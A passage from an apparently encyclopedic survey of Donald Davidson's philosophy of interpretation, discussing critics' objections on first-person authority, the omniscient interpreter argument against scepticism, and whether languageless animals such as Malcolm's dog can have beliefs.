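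Lepore and Ludwig also object to the first step, an objection that goes back to Bruce Vermazen. Davidson begins with a case in which both parties know that the speaker holds the sentence true. Usually only the speaker knows this. Suppose that the woman sits through a dinner party without mentioning Wagner. The man next to her knows what "Wagner died happy" would mean if she said it, but he doesn't know whether she believes it. She knows that she does. So the difference between them cannot come from a difference in knowledge of meaning. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that Davidson's explanation works only for thoughts that people sincerely express, and that much of the difference between knowing our own minds and knowing other people's concerns thoughts that nobody has put into words.

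I think this objection is decisive against the argument as an explanation of authority in general. It is weaker against Davidson's view that the interpreter misses nothing. His idealised interpreter knows which sentences the woman holds true whether or not she utters them, so he knows more than the man at the dinner party. But that makes the interpreter a poor model for explaining why the man has to take her word for it.

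### When the speaker and the listener share a language

Gildenhuys objects that a difference in knowledge of meaning does not fit how people who share linguistic conventions behave. Two neighbours who grew up speaking English do not normally work out what each other's words mean. If one says "It's raining", the other knows what she means as immediately as she does. If Davidson's argument were right, her authority should shrink as the language becomes more familiar, but people defer to a speaker about her own beliefs just as readily when they have known her all their lives.

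Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, thinks that in ordinary understanding listeners rely on knowing what they mean by their own words, and take others to mean the same. He compares this to turning round to see what someone else is looking at. I cannot have your experience of seeing it, but if I look where you are looking, I can take what I see to be what you see. A child starts out treating the meaning a word has for her as simply the meaning it has, and may be surprised to discover that some people cannot understand her at all.

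It is hard to say what entitles a listener to assume that a speaker means by her words what he would mean by them. He cannot cite past occasions on which the assumption held without circularity, because he used the same assumption to identify what people meant on those occasions. Smith concludes that we make the assumption by default, without deriving it from evidence, and turn to deliberate interpretation only when it fails. If Smith is right, the ordinary listener is less like the radical interpreter than Davidson supposed, and the speaker's knowledge of her own meanings comes first in a way that Davidson's argument does not allow for.

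Smith's main worry is that an interpreter's theory could justifiably assign one meaning to a speaker's words while she takes them to mean something else. He therefore wants to know why her opinions about what she means, which she doesn't reach by interpretation, agree with the results of interpreting her. He suggests that the agreement comes from how we learn words. A child and a parent attend to the same object, each aware of the other's attention, and the child gives the sound she hears a meaning while checking what the parent is looking at. The child and parent fix the meaning together, so from the beginning another person is in a position to know what she means, although she doesn't learn it by observing herself.

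This is a plausible account of "dog" and "cup", but it needs a good deal more to explain "Wagner died happy". People don't learn "happy" by looking at a happy thing, as they learn "cup" by looking at a cup, and a child and her mother can't observe Wagner's death together. Smith acknowledges that other influences shape what we mean, including grammar. In the sentence "Mary expects to feed herself", English speakers take "herself" to refer to Mary. In "I wonder who Mary expects to feed herself", they never do, though most of them could not say why. Their authority over what the sentence means comes from a mental mechanism they know nothing about.

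### Two repairs to Davidson's argument

Gildenhuys, in her reading of Davidson, proposes that speaker and listener differ in what they know about the sentences the speaker holds true, rather than about meanings. The speaker knows which sentences these are, and the listener may not. This accounts well for the dinner party, where the man knows what "Wagner died happy" means but not whether the woman accepts it. It also accounts for neighbours who share a language, because they can understand each other's words perfectly without knowing each other's opinions.

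But holding a sentence true is very close to the attitude whose special status needs explaining. Gildenhuys sees that this may make her explanation circular. If the woman knows that she believes Wagner died happy because she knows that she holds the sentence true, we have to ask how she knows she holds it true. Transparency helps somewhat, because she can find out whether she holds "Wagner died happy" true by thinking about Wagner, just as she can find out whether she believes that leopards are dangerous by thinking about leopards. This method needs no evidence about her behaviour, and nobody else can use it to find out what she believes. It does not yet explain why she reaches the answer that an ideal interpreter would give.

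Rogonyan, whose defence of the temperature analogy came up in Kurt's case, reads Davidson's difference as a causal one. He imagines a speaker who says "Snow is white" and a listener who knows everything Davidson's critics worry about, namely that she holds the sentence true, what she means by it, and, as well as she does, what would make it true. Rogonyan thinks the two still differ, because the circumstances that make her words true cause her to say them, while for the listener they are evidence of what she means. The listener has to reconstruct a connection between her words and the world that already exists in her case, and he may get it wrong if, for example, she is being ironic. If he says "Snow is white" himself, his words are a separate effect with their own history.

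This reading attractively makes the speaker's advantage ordinary. She has her own causal history, and we need no private inner space to account for it. The reading also explains why she does not have to interpret herself. But it has trouble with false beliefs. If Wagner died miserable, his dying happy cannot have caused the woman to say anything, yet she knows just as well that she believes he died happy. Rogonyan can reply that the relevant causes include her whole history of learning and using the words. That is reasonable, but the listener's false beliefs have histories too, and having a history is not the same as knowing what one thinks. Rain causes the reading on a rain gauge without giving the gauge any knowledge of the weather. Davidson advised against putting much weight on the word "know" here, and was content to say that a speaker usually cannot misuse her own words. Someone who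 wanted an explanation of self-knowledge may feel that he has changed the subject.

### Whether the speaker knows something the interpreter misses

Lepore and Ludwig argue that first-person authority is incompatible with Davidson's view, which is a stronger charge than that he failed to explain it. They start from the idea that a rational agent knows her own attitudes and meanings without inference. An interpreter is himself such an agent, so he must recognise that someone can have a perspective on her own thoughts that does not depend on behaviour. If two interpretations fit all his evidence, the interpreter must admit that one may be right and the other wrong, because the subject has this other perspective. He would then have to regard interpretation as an attempt to discover facts that behaviour does not settle, and the exhaustion claim would be false.

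Gross thinks this argument conflates two claims about evidence. The first, the exhaustion claim, is that a radical interpreter's evidence is sufficient to settle the facts. The second is that anyone who attributes a meaning or belief must base the attribution on that evidence. Davidson needs only the first claim. First-person authority counts against the second, which he can give up.

An example from outside the philosophy of language may help. A woman with her eyes shut knows whether her arm is bent without measuring it. An observer can also find out with a protractor, and his measurement is enough to settle the matter. If they disagree and he has measured properly, she is wrong. Her way of knowing is quite different from his and usually very reliable, but it gives her no access to a fact about the angle of her arm that he couldn't measure with the protractor.

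In another version of their challenge, Lepore and Ludwig argue that the application of a theoretical concept must be justified by inference, that we know our own attitudes and meanings without inference, and that the concepts of attitude and meaning are therefore not theoretical. Gross's distinction offers a reply to the first premise. A concept may have no content beyond what it contributes to organising a body of evidence, and a person may still be entitled to apply it to herself without consulting that evidence. Gross replies similarly to their argument from the interpreter's knowledge of his own perceptual experience, an argument that bears on whether interpretation presupposes a mind already understood.

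The woman who accepts "A is green" is a harder case. The interpreter cannot tell whether her word "green" covers only greens or also the blues nearest to green. Suppose she holds true the sentence "By 'green' I mean green, and not green or bluish". The interpreter will grant her authority and treat this as something she knows, but he still has to interpret the sentence, and he can do so in two ways. On the narrow theory, she is excluding the nearest blues. On the wide theory, her "green" already covers those blues, and if he also shifts her word "bluish" a little further along the spectrum, she is excluding the blues after them. Her statement is true on both theories, so it does not help him choose between them.

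Most people will feel that she knows which of the two she means, whatever the interpreter makes of her words. Davidson thought this feeling came from a mistaken picture of belief, in which having a belief is like holding a card with its content printed on it, and the believer can read the card perfectly. The interpreter's two theories then describe two different cards, and she can see which one she is holding. Davidson denied that such objects exist, because nothing could both fix what a thought is about and be fully open to the thinker's view. Without them, he thought, we have no reason to suppose that she knows anything beyond what each theory already describes in its own way.

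Gross argues that first-person authority gives Lepore and Ludwig no independent reason to think that an accurate report about oneself could conflict with a proper radical interpretation, but doesn't claim to have proved Davidson right. Lepore and Ludwig's remaining reason is the difficulty of accepting two incompatible interpretations at once, which arose over Kurt's "Es regnet". It is not clear that this difficulty depends on first-person authority.

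Gross does find one place where self-knowledge may add something. Suppose that the interpreter and his subject speak the same language, and that his evidence leaves him undecided whether her sentence "Alpha is a rabbit" is about a rabbit or a squirrel. He knows that his own sentence "Alpha is a rabbit" is about a rabbit, so if they share a language, hers is too. But a radical interpreter is not allowed to know that they share a language, so he can't draw this conclusion. Her neighbours can, because they reasonably presume that she speaks as they do. If neighbours can sometimes know what a person means when a radical interpreter cannot, then, Gross remarks, "so much the worse for radical interpreters". However, this would show that the interpreter had missed a fact only if the objection to accepting both interpretations succeeds.

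### Evidence that neither of them has

A philosopher can doubt the exhaustion claim without believing in private meanings. Davidson supported the claim by insisting that meaning is public, which Smith points out can be understood in two ways. The weaker version is that someone else could know whatever a person means by her words. The stronger version is that her behaviour displays what she means. Smith accepts the weaker version, since people could not communicate if it were false, but denies that the stronger one follows, because other people might discover what she means partly from facts that do not show in her behaviour.

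Gross describes what such facts might look like. After a horrible afternoon, a man gestures towards a bar and says "I need a drink". According to one theory of his language, he has two nouns spelled "drink", one for any liquid that people drink and one for alcohol. According to another, he has only the general noun, and his listeners work out from the situation that he wants alcohol. Introspection may not tell him which theory is correct. But psychologists could test whether a person can lose one use of the word and keep the other, which would suggest two nouns. They could also measure the electrical activity in a listener's brain about 400 milliseconds after the word, when a characteristic dip appears if the listener has to work harder to fit meanings together, as with metaphors. A dip would arguably favour the theory with one noun.

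Davidson ruled this evidence out by restricting the interpreter to what would be "plainly available to an observer unaided by instruments". Gross doubts that brain recordings could show whether a speaker means green or green-or-bluish, or Wilt or his shadow. He also admits that ordinary behavioural tests might be enough to decide how many nouns "drink" is, so the example shows only that such evidence could matter in principle. Still, it suggests a better way to challenge Davidson than appealing to what the speaker knows about herself. If we can use scientific instruments to settle a question about meaning that the interpreter's evidence leaves open, then the interpreter has missed a fact, and the speaker may have missed it too.

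### Why the two perspectives agree

Gross's distinction shows that a speaker can know her beliefs without evidence even if an interpreter's evidence is enough to settle them, but it does not explain why her reports agree with correct interpretations of her. The woman's report of her arm's angle agrees with the protractor because nerves in her muscles and joints respond to the same angle that the protractor measures. Interpretivists cannot simply say that her report of a belief responds to the belief in the same way, since they deny that the belief is an inner item there for her to report.

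They can say that the interpreter counts her sincere reports as evidence and tries to make them true. This guarantees some agreement, but less than one might hope. The woman who fears her husband says that he is innocent and acts as if he were guilty, and an interpreter has to decide how much weight to give her words and her actions. If he always gives her words priority, he cannot discover that she is deceiving herself. If he sometimes overrules her, we need to know what makes her right when he doesn't.

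Davidson's argument also leaves one kind of self-knowledge unexplained. He has an account of why a speaker can safely say what she means by repeating her own words. But she can also say what she does not mean, for example that she is not talking about squirrels, and she cannot do that just by repeating her words. Gross notes that Davidson would have to say more about such denials.

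## The omniscient interpreter: whether interpretation presupposes a mind already understood

An interpreter can judge Kurt to be largely right only by the interpreter's own beliefs, so the two can understand each other while sharing the same mistakes. Davidson wanted to show that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, so in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (1977) he imagined an interpreter who makes no mistakes and knows everything about the world except what the subject believes, wants and means.

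### An interpreter who makes no mistakes

Davidson saw "nothing absurd in the idea of an omniscient interpreter". Such a being would work out what someone means as anyone else does, by relying on his own beliefs. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson added that he also knows what does and would cause the speaker to accept any of her sentences. The argument then goes as follows:

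1. The omniscient interpreter could interpret any speaker correctly.
2. Any interpreter must agree with the speaker about most things, because otherwise he cannot make sense of her.
3. Everything the omniscient interpreter believes is true.
4. So most of what the speaker believes is true.

"Most" can't refer to a number here, since nobody knows how to count beliefs. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, defends a version of the argument and takes the second step to require broad agreement on many of the important topics the speaker has beliefs about. The omniscient interpreter knows a great deal that the speaker has never considered, but the speaker's ignorance of those things doesn't make her beliefs false.

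According to Reynolds, the second step follows from how interpretation has to begin, so it does not depend on preferring charity to Grandy's principle of humanity. An interpreter who decides that a sentence is about the rabbit that prompted it must himself believe there was a rabbit, so he must regard the first beliefs he attributes as true.

Many background beliefs have to be true as well. A man who knows no astronomy may be wrong about what clouds and the sun are made of, but he can still believe that a cloud is passing in front of the sun. He knows that clouds bring rain and shade, and that he could not hit the sun with a stone. If he denied even that clouds appear in the sky, it would be hard to say that his beliefs were about clouds.

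*Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* (Ward 1989) discusses two critics who reject this. Colin McGinn argued that a belief can get its content from its place among other beliefs even if none of them is true. Jonathan Bennett argued that an interpreter with mostly false beliefs could understand a speaker who shared them. The omniscient interpreter is supposed to answer Bennett, since nobody can agree with an omniscient interpreter and be wrong. But Bennett thought the device made Davidson's second step less plausible, because it is hard to believe that a being who knew everything would have to share most of the beliefs of anyone he interpreted. Ward replies that Bennett assumes people could be mostly mistaken, which is what the argument denies. Bennett does assume this, but the second step assumes the opposite, so Ward's reply does not settle the dispute.

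### From what he would find to what is so

Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, objected to the move from the omniscient interpreter to actual people. As Reynolds reports, they read Davidson as relying on the claim that if there were an omniscient interpreter who used Davidson's methods, he would believe that most of what Jones believes is true. But a world with such an interpreter might be very different from ours. If a police car were parked beside a motorway, the officer would see most drivers keeping to the speed limit, because drivers slow down when they see one. It doesn't follow that most drivers are keeping to the limit now. Similarly, Jones might be mostly right in the nearest world that contains an omniscient interpreter and mostly wrong in the actual one. *Possibly v. actually the case* (2003) considers the related charge that the argument shows only that most beliefs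 could be true. A sceptic can accept this, because it leaves open that most of them are false.

Reynolds restates the argument without the conditional. He starts with a possible world that contains a believer, then considers a second world that matches it in every respect that doesn't involve minds or meanings, except for whatever it takes to include an omniscient interpreter. This need not be the nearest world that contains one. The interpreter is never wrong and finds the believer mostly right, so in the second world she is mostly right. Since the two worlds are so similar, she must be mostly right in the first world too. The setup is like hiding the police car behind a hedge so that the officer sees how people drive when they don't know he is there.

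The repair assumes that facts about minds and meanings depend on other facts, so two worlds that match in those other facts also match in what people believe. Reynolds calls this view commonly accepted. If it is right, he has answered Foley and Fumerton, and the argument depends almost entirely on its second step.

Reynolds thinks the most important objection to that step is that an omniscient interpreter would have evidence we lack. Such an interpreter might know what the speaker's experiences are like, or what types of state her brain is in, and attribute to her the beliefs that usually go with them, however false they are. To test this idea, Reynolds imagines aliens who raise exact replicas of human beings, each suspended in empty space thousands of miles from any ordinary object. The aliens' technology affects each replica's body just as the world affects her twin on Earth. When she makes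 the movements of eating, for example, food appears in the appropriate part of her body. To an onlooker, she seems to eat without food or a fork and to get into a car that isn't there.

Reynolds denies that she is massively mistaken, though she appears to be. She has spent her life adjusting to the effects of the technology, and she suffers if she responds wrongly. If she doesn't "step out of the path" of the car, she will be hurt just as her twin would be. Her responses therefore track something real. An interpreter who ties beliefs to their causes could say that her "car" beliefs are about some state of the aliens' machinery and are mostly true. Someone who thinks that experience determines what beliefs are about will say that she wrongly believes there is a car in front of her. Asking what an omniscient interpreter would conclude doesn't help, because the answer depends on which of these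 views is right.

### Whether we could interpret him

Ward defends a version of the argument in which we interpret the omniscient being, rather than it interpreting us. He reasons that if we can make sense of an omniscient being who speaks a language, we must in principle be able to interpret its language. To do that, we must share a coherent system of beliefs with it. Since all of its beliefs are true, most of ours must be true too.

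Hurtado (1989), in *Ward on Davidson's Refutation of Scepticism*, objects that Davidson has the omniscient being interpret us, and that radical interpretation carries "no guarantee of symmetry". In an example Hurtado takes from P. F. Strawson, a community of intelligent beings forms all its ideas from sounds. We can hear whatever they hear, so we could in principle interpret them, but they couldn't interpret what we say about the things we see and touch. Hurtado seems to be right. Changing places removed some of the differences between Kurt and his interpreter because each could perceive what the other was talking about. If only one party can do this, interpretation may work perfectly in one direction and be impossible in the other.

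Hurtado also doubts that any being could hold every true belief. When a woman thinks "I am standing here", an omniscient being can think that she is standing there, but that may not be the same belief. If it isn't, there is a true belief that only she can have. This doesn't help the sceptic, who claims that our own beliefs are mistaken, but it does suggest that knowing everything about the world might not include knowing it from each person's point of view.

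According to *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2007), Davidson retracted the argument 22 years after publishing it. The paper defends it and attributes its apparent implausibility to Davidson's suggestion that an omniscient being would use the same methods as a fallible human interpreter. Hurtado's diagnosis explains why Davidson could do without the omniscient interpreter. The argument relies on a premise that goes back to Quine, that the causes which do or would lead a speaker to accept a sentence settle its meaning as far as anything does. Only someone who accepts this premise has reason to think that an omniscient interpreter would find us mostly right, and the premise already gives them most of Davidson's case against the sceptic.

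In 1994 Davidson denied that he had ever argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation. Byrne takes him to mean only that human languages happen to be open to it, and points out that a fact about the languages people happen to speak can't show that massive error is impossible.

### What gives the interpreter beliefs

Davidson stipulated that all of the omniscient interpreter's beliefs are true, but he did not specify what makes them beliefs. If a person has beliefs because an interpreter could correctly attribute them to her, something must also give the interpreter his beliefs.

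Suppose first that only actual interpretation counts. Ann has beliefs because Ben interprets her, Ben has the beliefs he needs to interpret her because Cara interprets him, and Cara needs an interpreter too. If the series never ends, each person in it has beliefs only if the next person does, and nothing explains why any of them has beliefs. If the series ends with someone who has beliefs without an interpreter, it is hard to see why Ann needed one. The requirement is implausible anyway, since a hermit doesn't lose his beliefs when the last person who knew him dies.

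Byrne discusses a similar regress about Peacocke's brainless body, which a computer on Mars controls. If it mattered whether thinking Martians were behind the computer, an interpreter would first have to find out whether they were thinkers or puppets of the Venusians, who might in turn be puppets of the Plutonians. Byrne avoids this regress by arguing that the puppeteers are not essential to the example. If someone shrank the computer and put it inside the body, our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same. But an interpretivist who requires actual interpreters can't remove Ben in this way, because Ben's attributions are supposed to give Ann her beliefs.

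An interpretivist can say instead that Ann believes whatever a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to her. No such interpreter has to exist, so the series of people never starts. One problem with this proposal resembles the problem with the police car. Byrne imagines a man with extraordinary powers of perception who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter came to observe him, he would notice and give up the belief. Byrne allows that Davidson's interpreter could avoid this by working from a complete record of the evidence, without going near the man.

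But a record of what people actually do is not enough either. A woman out walking alone glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it, and forgets it before she gets home. She believed a rabbit was there, since she would have mentioned it to a rabbit hunter if she had met one. To discover this belief, an interpreter has to know what she would have done in situations that never arose. Davidson's omniscient interpreter knows this, but Byrne objects that no neighbour or anthropologist has an enormous stock of such knowledge. The success of ordinary interpretation is therefore poor evidence that the omniscient interpreter would discover exactly what people believe.

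One can also appeal to correct interpretation without positing an interpreter. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* attributes to Robert Williams the view that a subject's attitudes are whatever a correct interpretation attributes to her. An interpretation is correct if it makes her actions reasonable in her circumstances. Nobody needs to have thought of it, just as a chess problem can have a solution that nobody has found. Like Lewis's observer of Karl, an "ideal interpreter" is then only a vivid way of describing the standard a correct interpretation meets.

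This ends the regress, but by Byrne's test the view is no longer interpretivism, because it works without an interpreter. It also has to say what makes an interpretation correct without relying on anyone's attitudes, which is hard. Noam Chomsky observed that sea water contains far more chemicals besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we call only the sea "water". He thought what counts as water depends on human interests. So the correct interpretation of "water" may also depend on interests, and then we need to know whose.

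The interests that guide an interpretation can't simply be the interpreter's. Williams objects that each person's beliefs would then depend on someone else's perspective, which would partly consist of other people's attitudes, "generating a morass of circularities". *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* adds that to interpret a talking lion, we would have to go by what interests the lion. But a lion's interests include its desires, which are among the things an interpretation is supposed to settle. Williams could reply that the correct interpretation settles beliefs, desires and meanings all at once, so none of them has to come first.

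The paper prefers a suggestion from John Hawthorne. Anyone who is interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining, so every agent has some interest in truth. An interpreter with only this interest doesn't impose his own concerns on the subject. But he still has an interest, so the paper accepts that the account is circular in the way Williams wanted to avoid. It gives up the hope of explaining minds entirely in other terms. Byrne admits that his formula has the same limitation.

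If Ann and Ben can give each other beliefs only by actually interpreting each other, the regress continues between them. Ann believes that it is raining only if Ben believes that she does. Ben believes this only if Ann believes that he believes it, and so on, so each needs infinitely many beliefs about the other's beliefs.

A less demanding rule would require only that each creature be disposed to interpret the other correctly. But suppose two robots have no beliefs. Neither is disposed to attribute a belief to the other, because it would need a belief to do so. The rule then implies that neither has beliefs, as we assumed. Two people who do have beliefs can satisfy the rule equally well, so it can't explain what they have that the robots lack. If the explanation is how each person behaves in their shared surroundings, then the other person's attributions don't make the difference. Davidson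 himself claimed only that thought requires a second creature, not that a second creature is enough for it.

The regress therefore defeats interpretivism if beliefs depend on actual attributions, but not if a correct interpretation can exist without anyone having thought of it. On an intermediate view, an ideal interpreter's judgements would match the facts about belief exactly. The regress shows that this view doesn't explain what beliefs are, but not that it is false.

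### Experience without an interpreter

Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality programme would say that Ann never needed an interpreter, because her conscious experience already gives her thoughts their content. There is something it is like to see a red cup, and according to the programme, this felt quality determines what the world would have to be like for the experience to be accurate. Causal connections between Ann and her surroundings can then fix further content. Supporters extend the account to emotions, and also to thinking, by arguing that there is something it is like to think a thought. If they are right, Ben's attributions to Ann are true or false reports of thoughts she has whether or not he interprets her.

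This view offers a simple answer to the regress. It would also undermine Davidson's case against the sceptic, because the woman in empty space has the experiences of someone getting into a car, and might well believe falsely that she is doing so. But the view has to explain how the quality of an experience can make it an experience of a cup. Reynolds considers the suggestion that experiences produce beliefs about the kinds of things they resemble, so that an elephant-shaped visual experience leads to beliefs about elephant-shaped animals. This is easier to understand for shapes than for things like prices or promises. Others, including Michael Tye, hold the reverse, that what an experience represents determines what it is like to have it.

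The phenomenal view also fits seeing better than believing. A woman who believes that Wagner died happy still believes it in dreamless sleep, when she has no conscious experience. Supporters of the view could say that she has the belief because she would have certain conscious thoughts if she woke up and considered the matter. But then her belief depends on what she would do in other circumstances, which is what an interpreter tries to find out. The regress doesn't force us to accept the phenomenal view, since Williams's appeal to a correct interpretation also ends it.

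### The interpreter's own experience

A separate argument concerns what an interpreter must know before he can begin, rather than what makes something a belief. Gross quotes it from Lepore and Ludwig. Applied to Kurt, it goes roughly as follows:

1. To interpret "Es regnet", the interpreter must know that it is raining near Kurt.
2. He knows this at least partly through his perceptual experience, and so he must know that he is having an experience of rain.
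3. Nobody can attribute an experience of this kind to someone without treating that person as a believer, so the interpreter has already applied the concept of belief to himself.
4. The concept of belief therefore can't be just a device for organising behaviour, because he needs it before he has any behaviour to organise.

The interpreter can't avoid this by interpreting his own behaviour first. He would have to perceive that behaviour, and so know about further experiences of his own. A second interpreter wouldn't help, since she would need to know about her own experiences too.

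One could reject the second step. Small children seem able to see that it is raining long before they have any idea what an experience is, so perhaps an interpreter needs only to have the experience, not to know that he is having it. Gross thinks this sort of reply is worth exploring, but he relies on another.

Davidson limits what the interpreter's evidence may contain, but Gross points out that this doesn't limit how the interpreter comes to know it. The evidence about Kurt concerns his sentences and the weather, not the interpreter's mind. A student has to look at a page to learn the axioms of geometry, but her proofs don't need a premise about her eyesight. For Davidson's purposes, Gross suggests, the interpreter might have been born with the evidence, received it from a god, or merely supposed it to be true. It matters only whether he could then interpret Kurt from that evidence alone.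 Gross's defence of the speaker's authority relied on a similar distinction.

Lepore and Ludwig also conclude that mental concepts are not "introduced fundamentally to help us systematize behavior". Gross answers that Davidson needn't claim that they are. Davidson later wrote that we have three kinds of knowledge, of the world, of other minds and of our own minds, and that none comes before the others. Davidson can therefore accept that the interpreter knows his own mind from the start, provided that this knowledge could not conflict with a correct radical interpretation of the interpreter.

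This reply succeeds against the argument as Lepore and Ludwig state it. The interpreter still needs a mind, but that doesn't threaten the method, because he can notice the rain and reason about Kurt without knowing what seeing and reasoning consist in, just as a carpenter can use a steel rule without knowing what steel is made of. The regress about what gives Ann and Ben their beliefs doesn't affect the method either, because people who already have beliefs can use them to find out about others.

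But an interpreter also uses his own mind to decide what his evidence shows. Suppose a coin lands heads five times, and a gambler then says something that might mean "Tails is due". An interpreter will find this translation natural because he is also tempted to think tails is more likely next time. He is using something he knows about himself to interpret the gambler, not just to find out what the gambler said and when. Gross's distinction doesn't cover this use.

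The interpreter relies on some understanding of his own mind when he interprets the gambler. Davidson could reply that the interpreter relies on standards of good reasoning, not on facts about himself. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as inferring, from what successful interpretation requires, that attributing beliefs correctly depends on norms of coherence and rationality. But no such norm recommends the gambler's mistake. To expect it, the interpreter has to know how people actually go wrong, and if he has never interpreted anyone else, he can only have learned this from himself. This doesn't start a new regress, because he can feel the temptation to make the mistake without interpreting himself.

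## The dog and the oak tree: subjects that cannot interpret in return

In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that people watching from a window would almost certainly be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

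Unlike Kurt, the dog can't change places with his interpreter, because he has no theory of what the people at the window mean. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argued that such a creature has no beliefs. He had lectured on the subject at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think", which he admitted was tendentious, since his argument concerns any creature without a language, whatever its species.

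### Which tree the dog has in mind

The people at the window explain the barking by the dog's belief about where the cat is and its desire to catch the cat. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight or the same tree as last time.

For a person, believing that the cat went up the oak is different from believing that it went up the oldest tree, even if the oak is the oldest tree. A woman who wrongly thinks the maple is older can believe the first and deny the second. So replacing one description of the tree with the other can make a true report of her belief false. Davidson used this as a test of whether we are really attributing a propositional attitude, and he didn't see how to apply it to the dog.

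One could avoid choosing a description by saying that the dog believes, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but if the dog has hardly any of them, nothing makes his belief a belief about a tree.

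Perhaps the dog thinks of the oak as something cats climb and he can't. Thinking of it this way requires fewer general beliefs, and his behaviour is some evidence for them. If he also barks up lamp posts after cats have climbed them, whether something is a tree probably doesn't matter to him. The test of swapping descriptions therefore gives a rough result even for a dog, though it will never distinguish "that oak" from "the oldest tree in sight".

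Davidson tolerated indeterminacy far more readily in Kurt's case. He accepted that "Wilt" could refer equally well to Wilt or to Wilt's shadow, but didn't conclude that Kurt means nothing. He could say that each theory of Kurt supplies a whole network of beliefs, whereas with the dog we soon run out of beliefs we know how to check. This difference is real but one of degree, and it seems a better reason for attributing few and vague beliefs to the dog than for attributing none.

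Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, also finds a gap in the logic. Suppose that both attitudes and sentences are sensitive to how one describes their objects. Unless only language has this feature, it does not follow that attitudes require language. Davidson himself said that these considerations only suggested that attitudes require language, so he offered a further argument.

### Belief and the idea of a mistake

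Davidson had already stated the main thesis in *Thought and Talk* (1975): a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. He did not mean that thinking is silent talking, or that there are words for every thought. Nor do the two speakers need to share a language, as long as each can interpret the other. In *Rational Animals* he argued for the thesis in two steps:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
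2. To have the concept of belief, it must have a language.

He supported the first step with an example about surprise. A woman believes she has a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson thought that merely ceasing to believe in the coin would not make her surprised. She must also notice that her earlier belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. He claimed that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. Every believer must therefore understand that beliefs can be false, and so that there is a way things are regardless of what she believes.

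Communication would supply this understanding, because two people who disagree about the coin must be talking about the same pocket, and they can't both be right. But Davidson needed to show that nothing else could supply it. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else a creature could come by the concept of objective truth. Jonathan Ellis quotes this passage in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* and asks why the concept could not be innate. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk*, a 2002 article, calls Davidson's defence of both steps "overly compressed and unconvincing".

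Malcolm accepted something like the second step and rejected the first. He held that the dog can believe that the cat went up the oak without having the *thought* that it did. In his view, having the thought would require the dog to be aware of its own awareness, and only this higher kind of thinking needs language.

Donald Weiss went further and tried to describe reflection in a creature without language. His example, which Davidson retells, is Arthur, a kind of super-dog from another planet. Arthur lives alone on Earth, where people watch him through a one-way mirror. He heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again more slowly and fails again. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, buries the metal in it and eventually succeeds.

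Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thinks about them. He objected only that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements took too much for granted. But if fifteen minutes of stillness followed by a successful new plan isn't evidence of surprise, it is hard to imagine what behavior by a creature without language would be. Surprise would then not help us find out whether such creatures have the concept of belief, because we would have to settle that question before calling them surprised.

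Roskies argues that Davidson's two steps look convincing because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between them. She distinguishes three possible meanings.

| Having the concept of belief means | Do believers need it? | Does it need language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can believe falsely, and in what circumstances | No, since two-year-olds have beliefs and seem to lack it | Disputed |
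| Treating others as having states that represent the world | Nobody has given a good argument that they do | The evidence is unclear |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No, judging by infants and monkeys |

The first step is hard to defend if we use the demanding sense. Many psychologists think that children don't understand false belief until about age four, yet a child of two or three can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed. If children understand false belief much earlier, as some experiments suggest, they do so before they have much language, and the second step fails instead.

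For the least demanding sense, Roskies relies on experiments like one by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies takes this to show that they expected two toys, noticed the mismatch and trusted their eyes over their expectation. She thinks this amounts to grasping that belief can differ from reality.

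Davidson could reply that the infants may have had one expectation and then another, without any view about the expectation that failed. Their longer looking doesn't rule this out. But this reply is also a problem for his own example, because the woman with the empty pocket could simply revise her expectation too. Davidson hasn't explained why a creature that only ever revised its beliefs in this way would not have beliefs, and the first step needs an argument for that.

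### Two lionesses and a gazelle

In *Externalisms*, his opening paper at a 1996 conference on his work, Davidson gave another reason why thought needs a second creature. His argument starts from the problem that a thought has many causes. The same problem arose for Kurt, whose acceptance of "Es regnet" goes with light reaching his eyes as well as with rain. When a woman sees a cow and thinks "cow", the causes of her thought run from the activity in her brain back to the Big Bang, so it isn't enough to say that the thought is about its cause.

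An interpreter watching a single animal can pick a cause, but he picks it by his own lights. Davidson imagined seeing a lioness stalk a gazelle. She changes course whenever the gazelle does, so he naturally says that the gazelle is the object of her attention. But he finds the gazelle salient himself, and, as he put it, "I decide on the basis of what catches my attention." What the lioness is supposed to have in mind then depends partly on the interpreter. Triangulation, Davidson's name for two creatures reacting to one object and to each other, is his attempt to remove that dependence. It goes like this:

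1. A lioness responds in similar ways on different occasions, which sorts the causes of her responses into groups. But each response still has a whole chain of causes.
2. A second lioness responds at the same times and places. The two animals do not share retinas, nerves or the particular light that enters their eyes. They do share the gazelle, where the two chains of causes meet.
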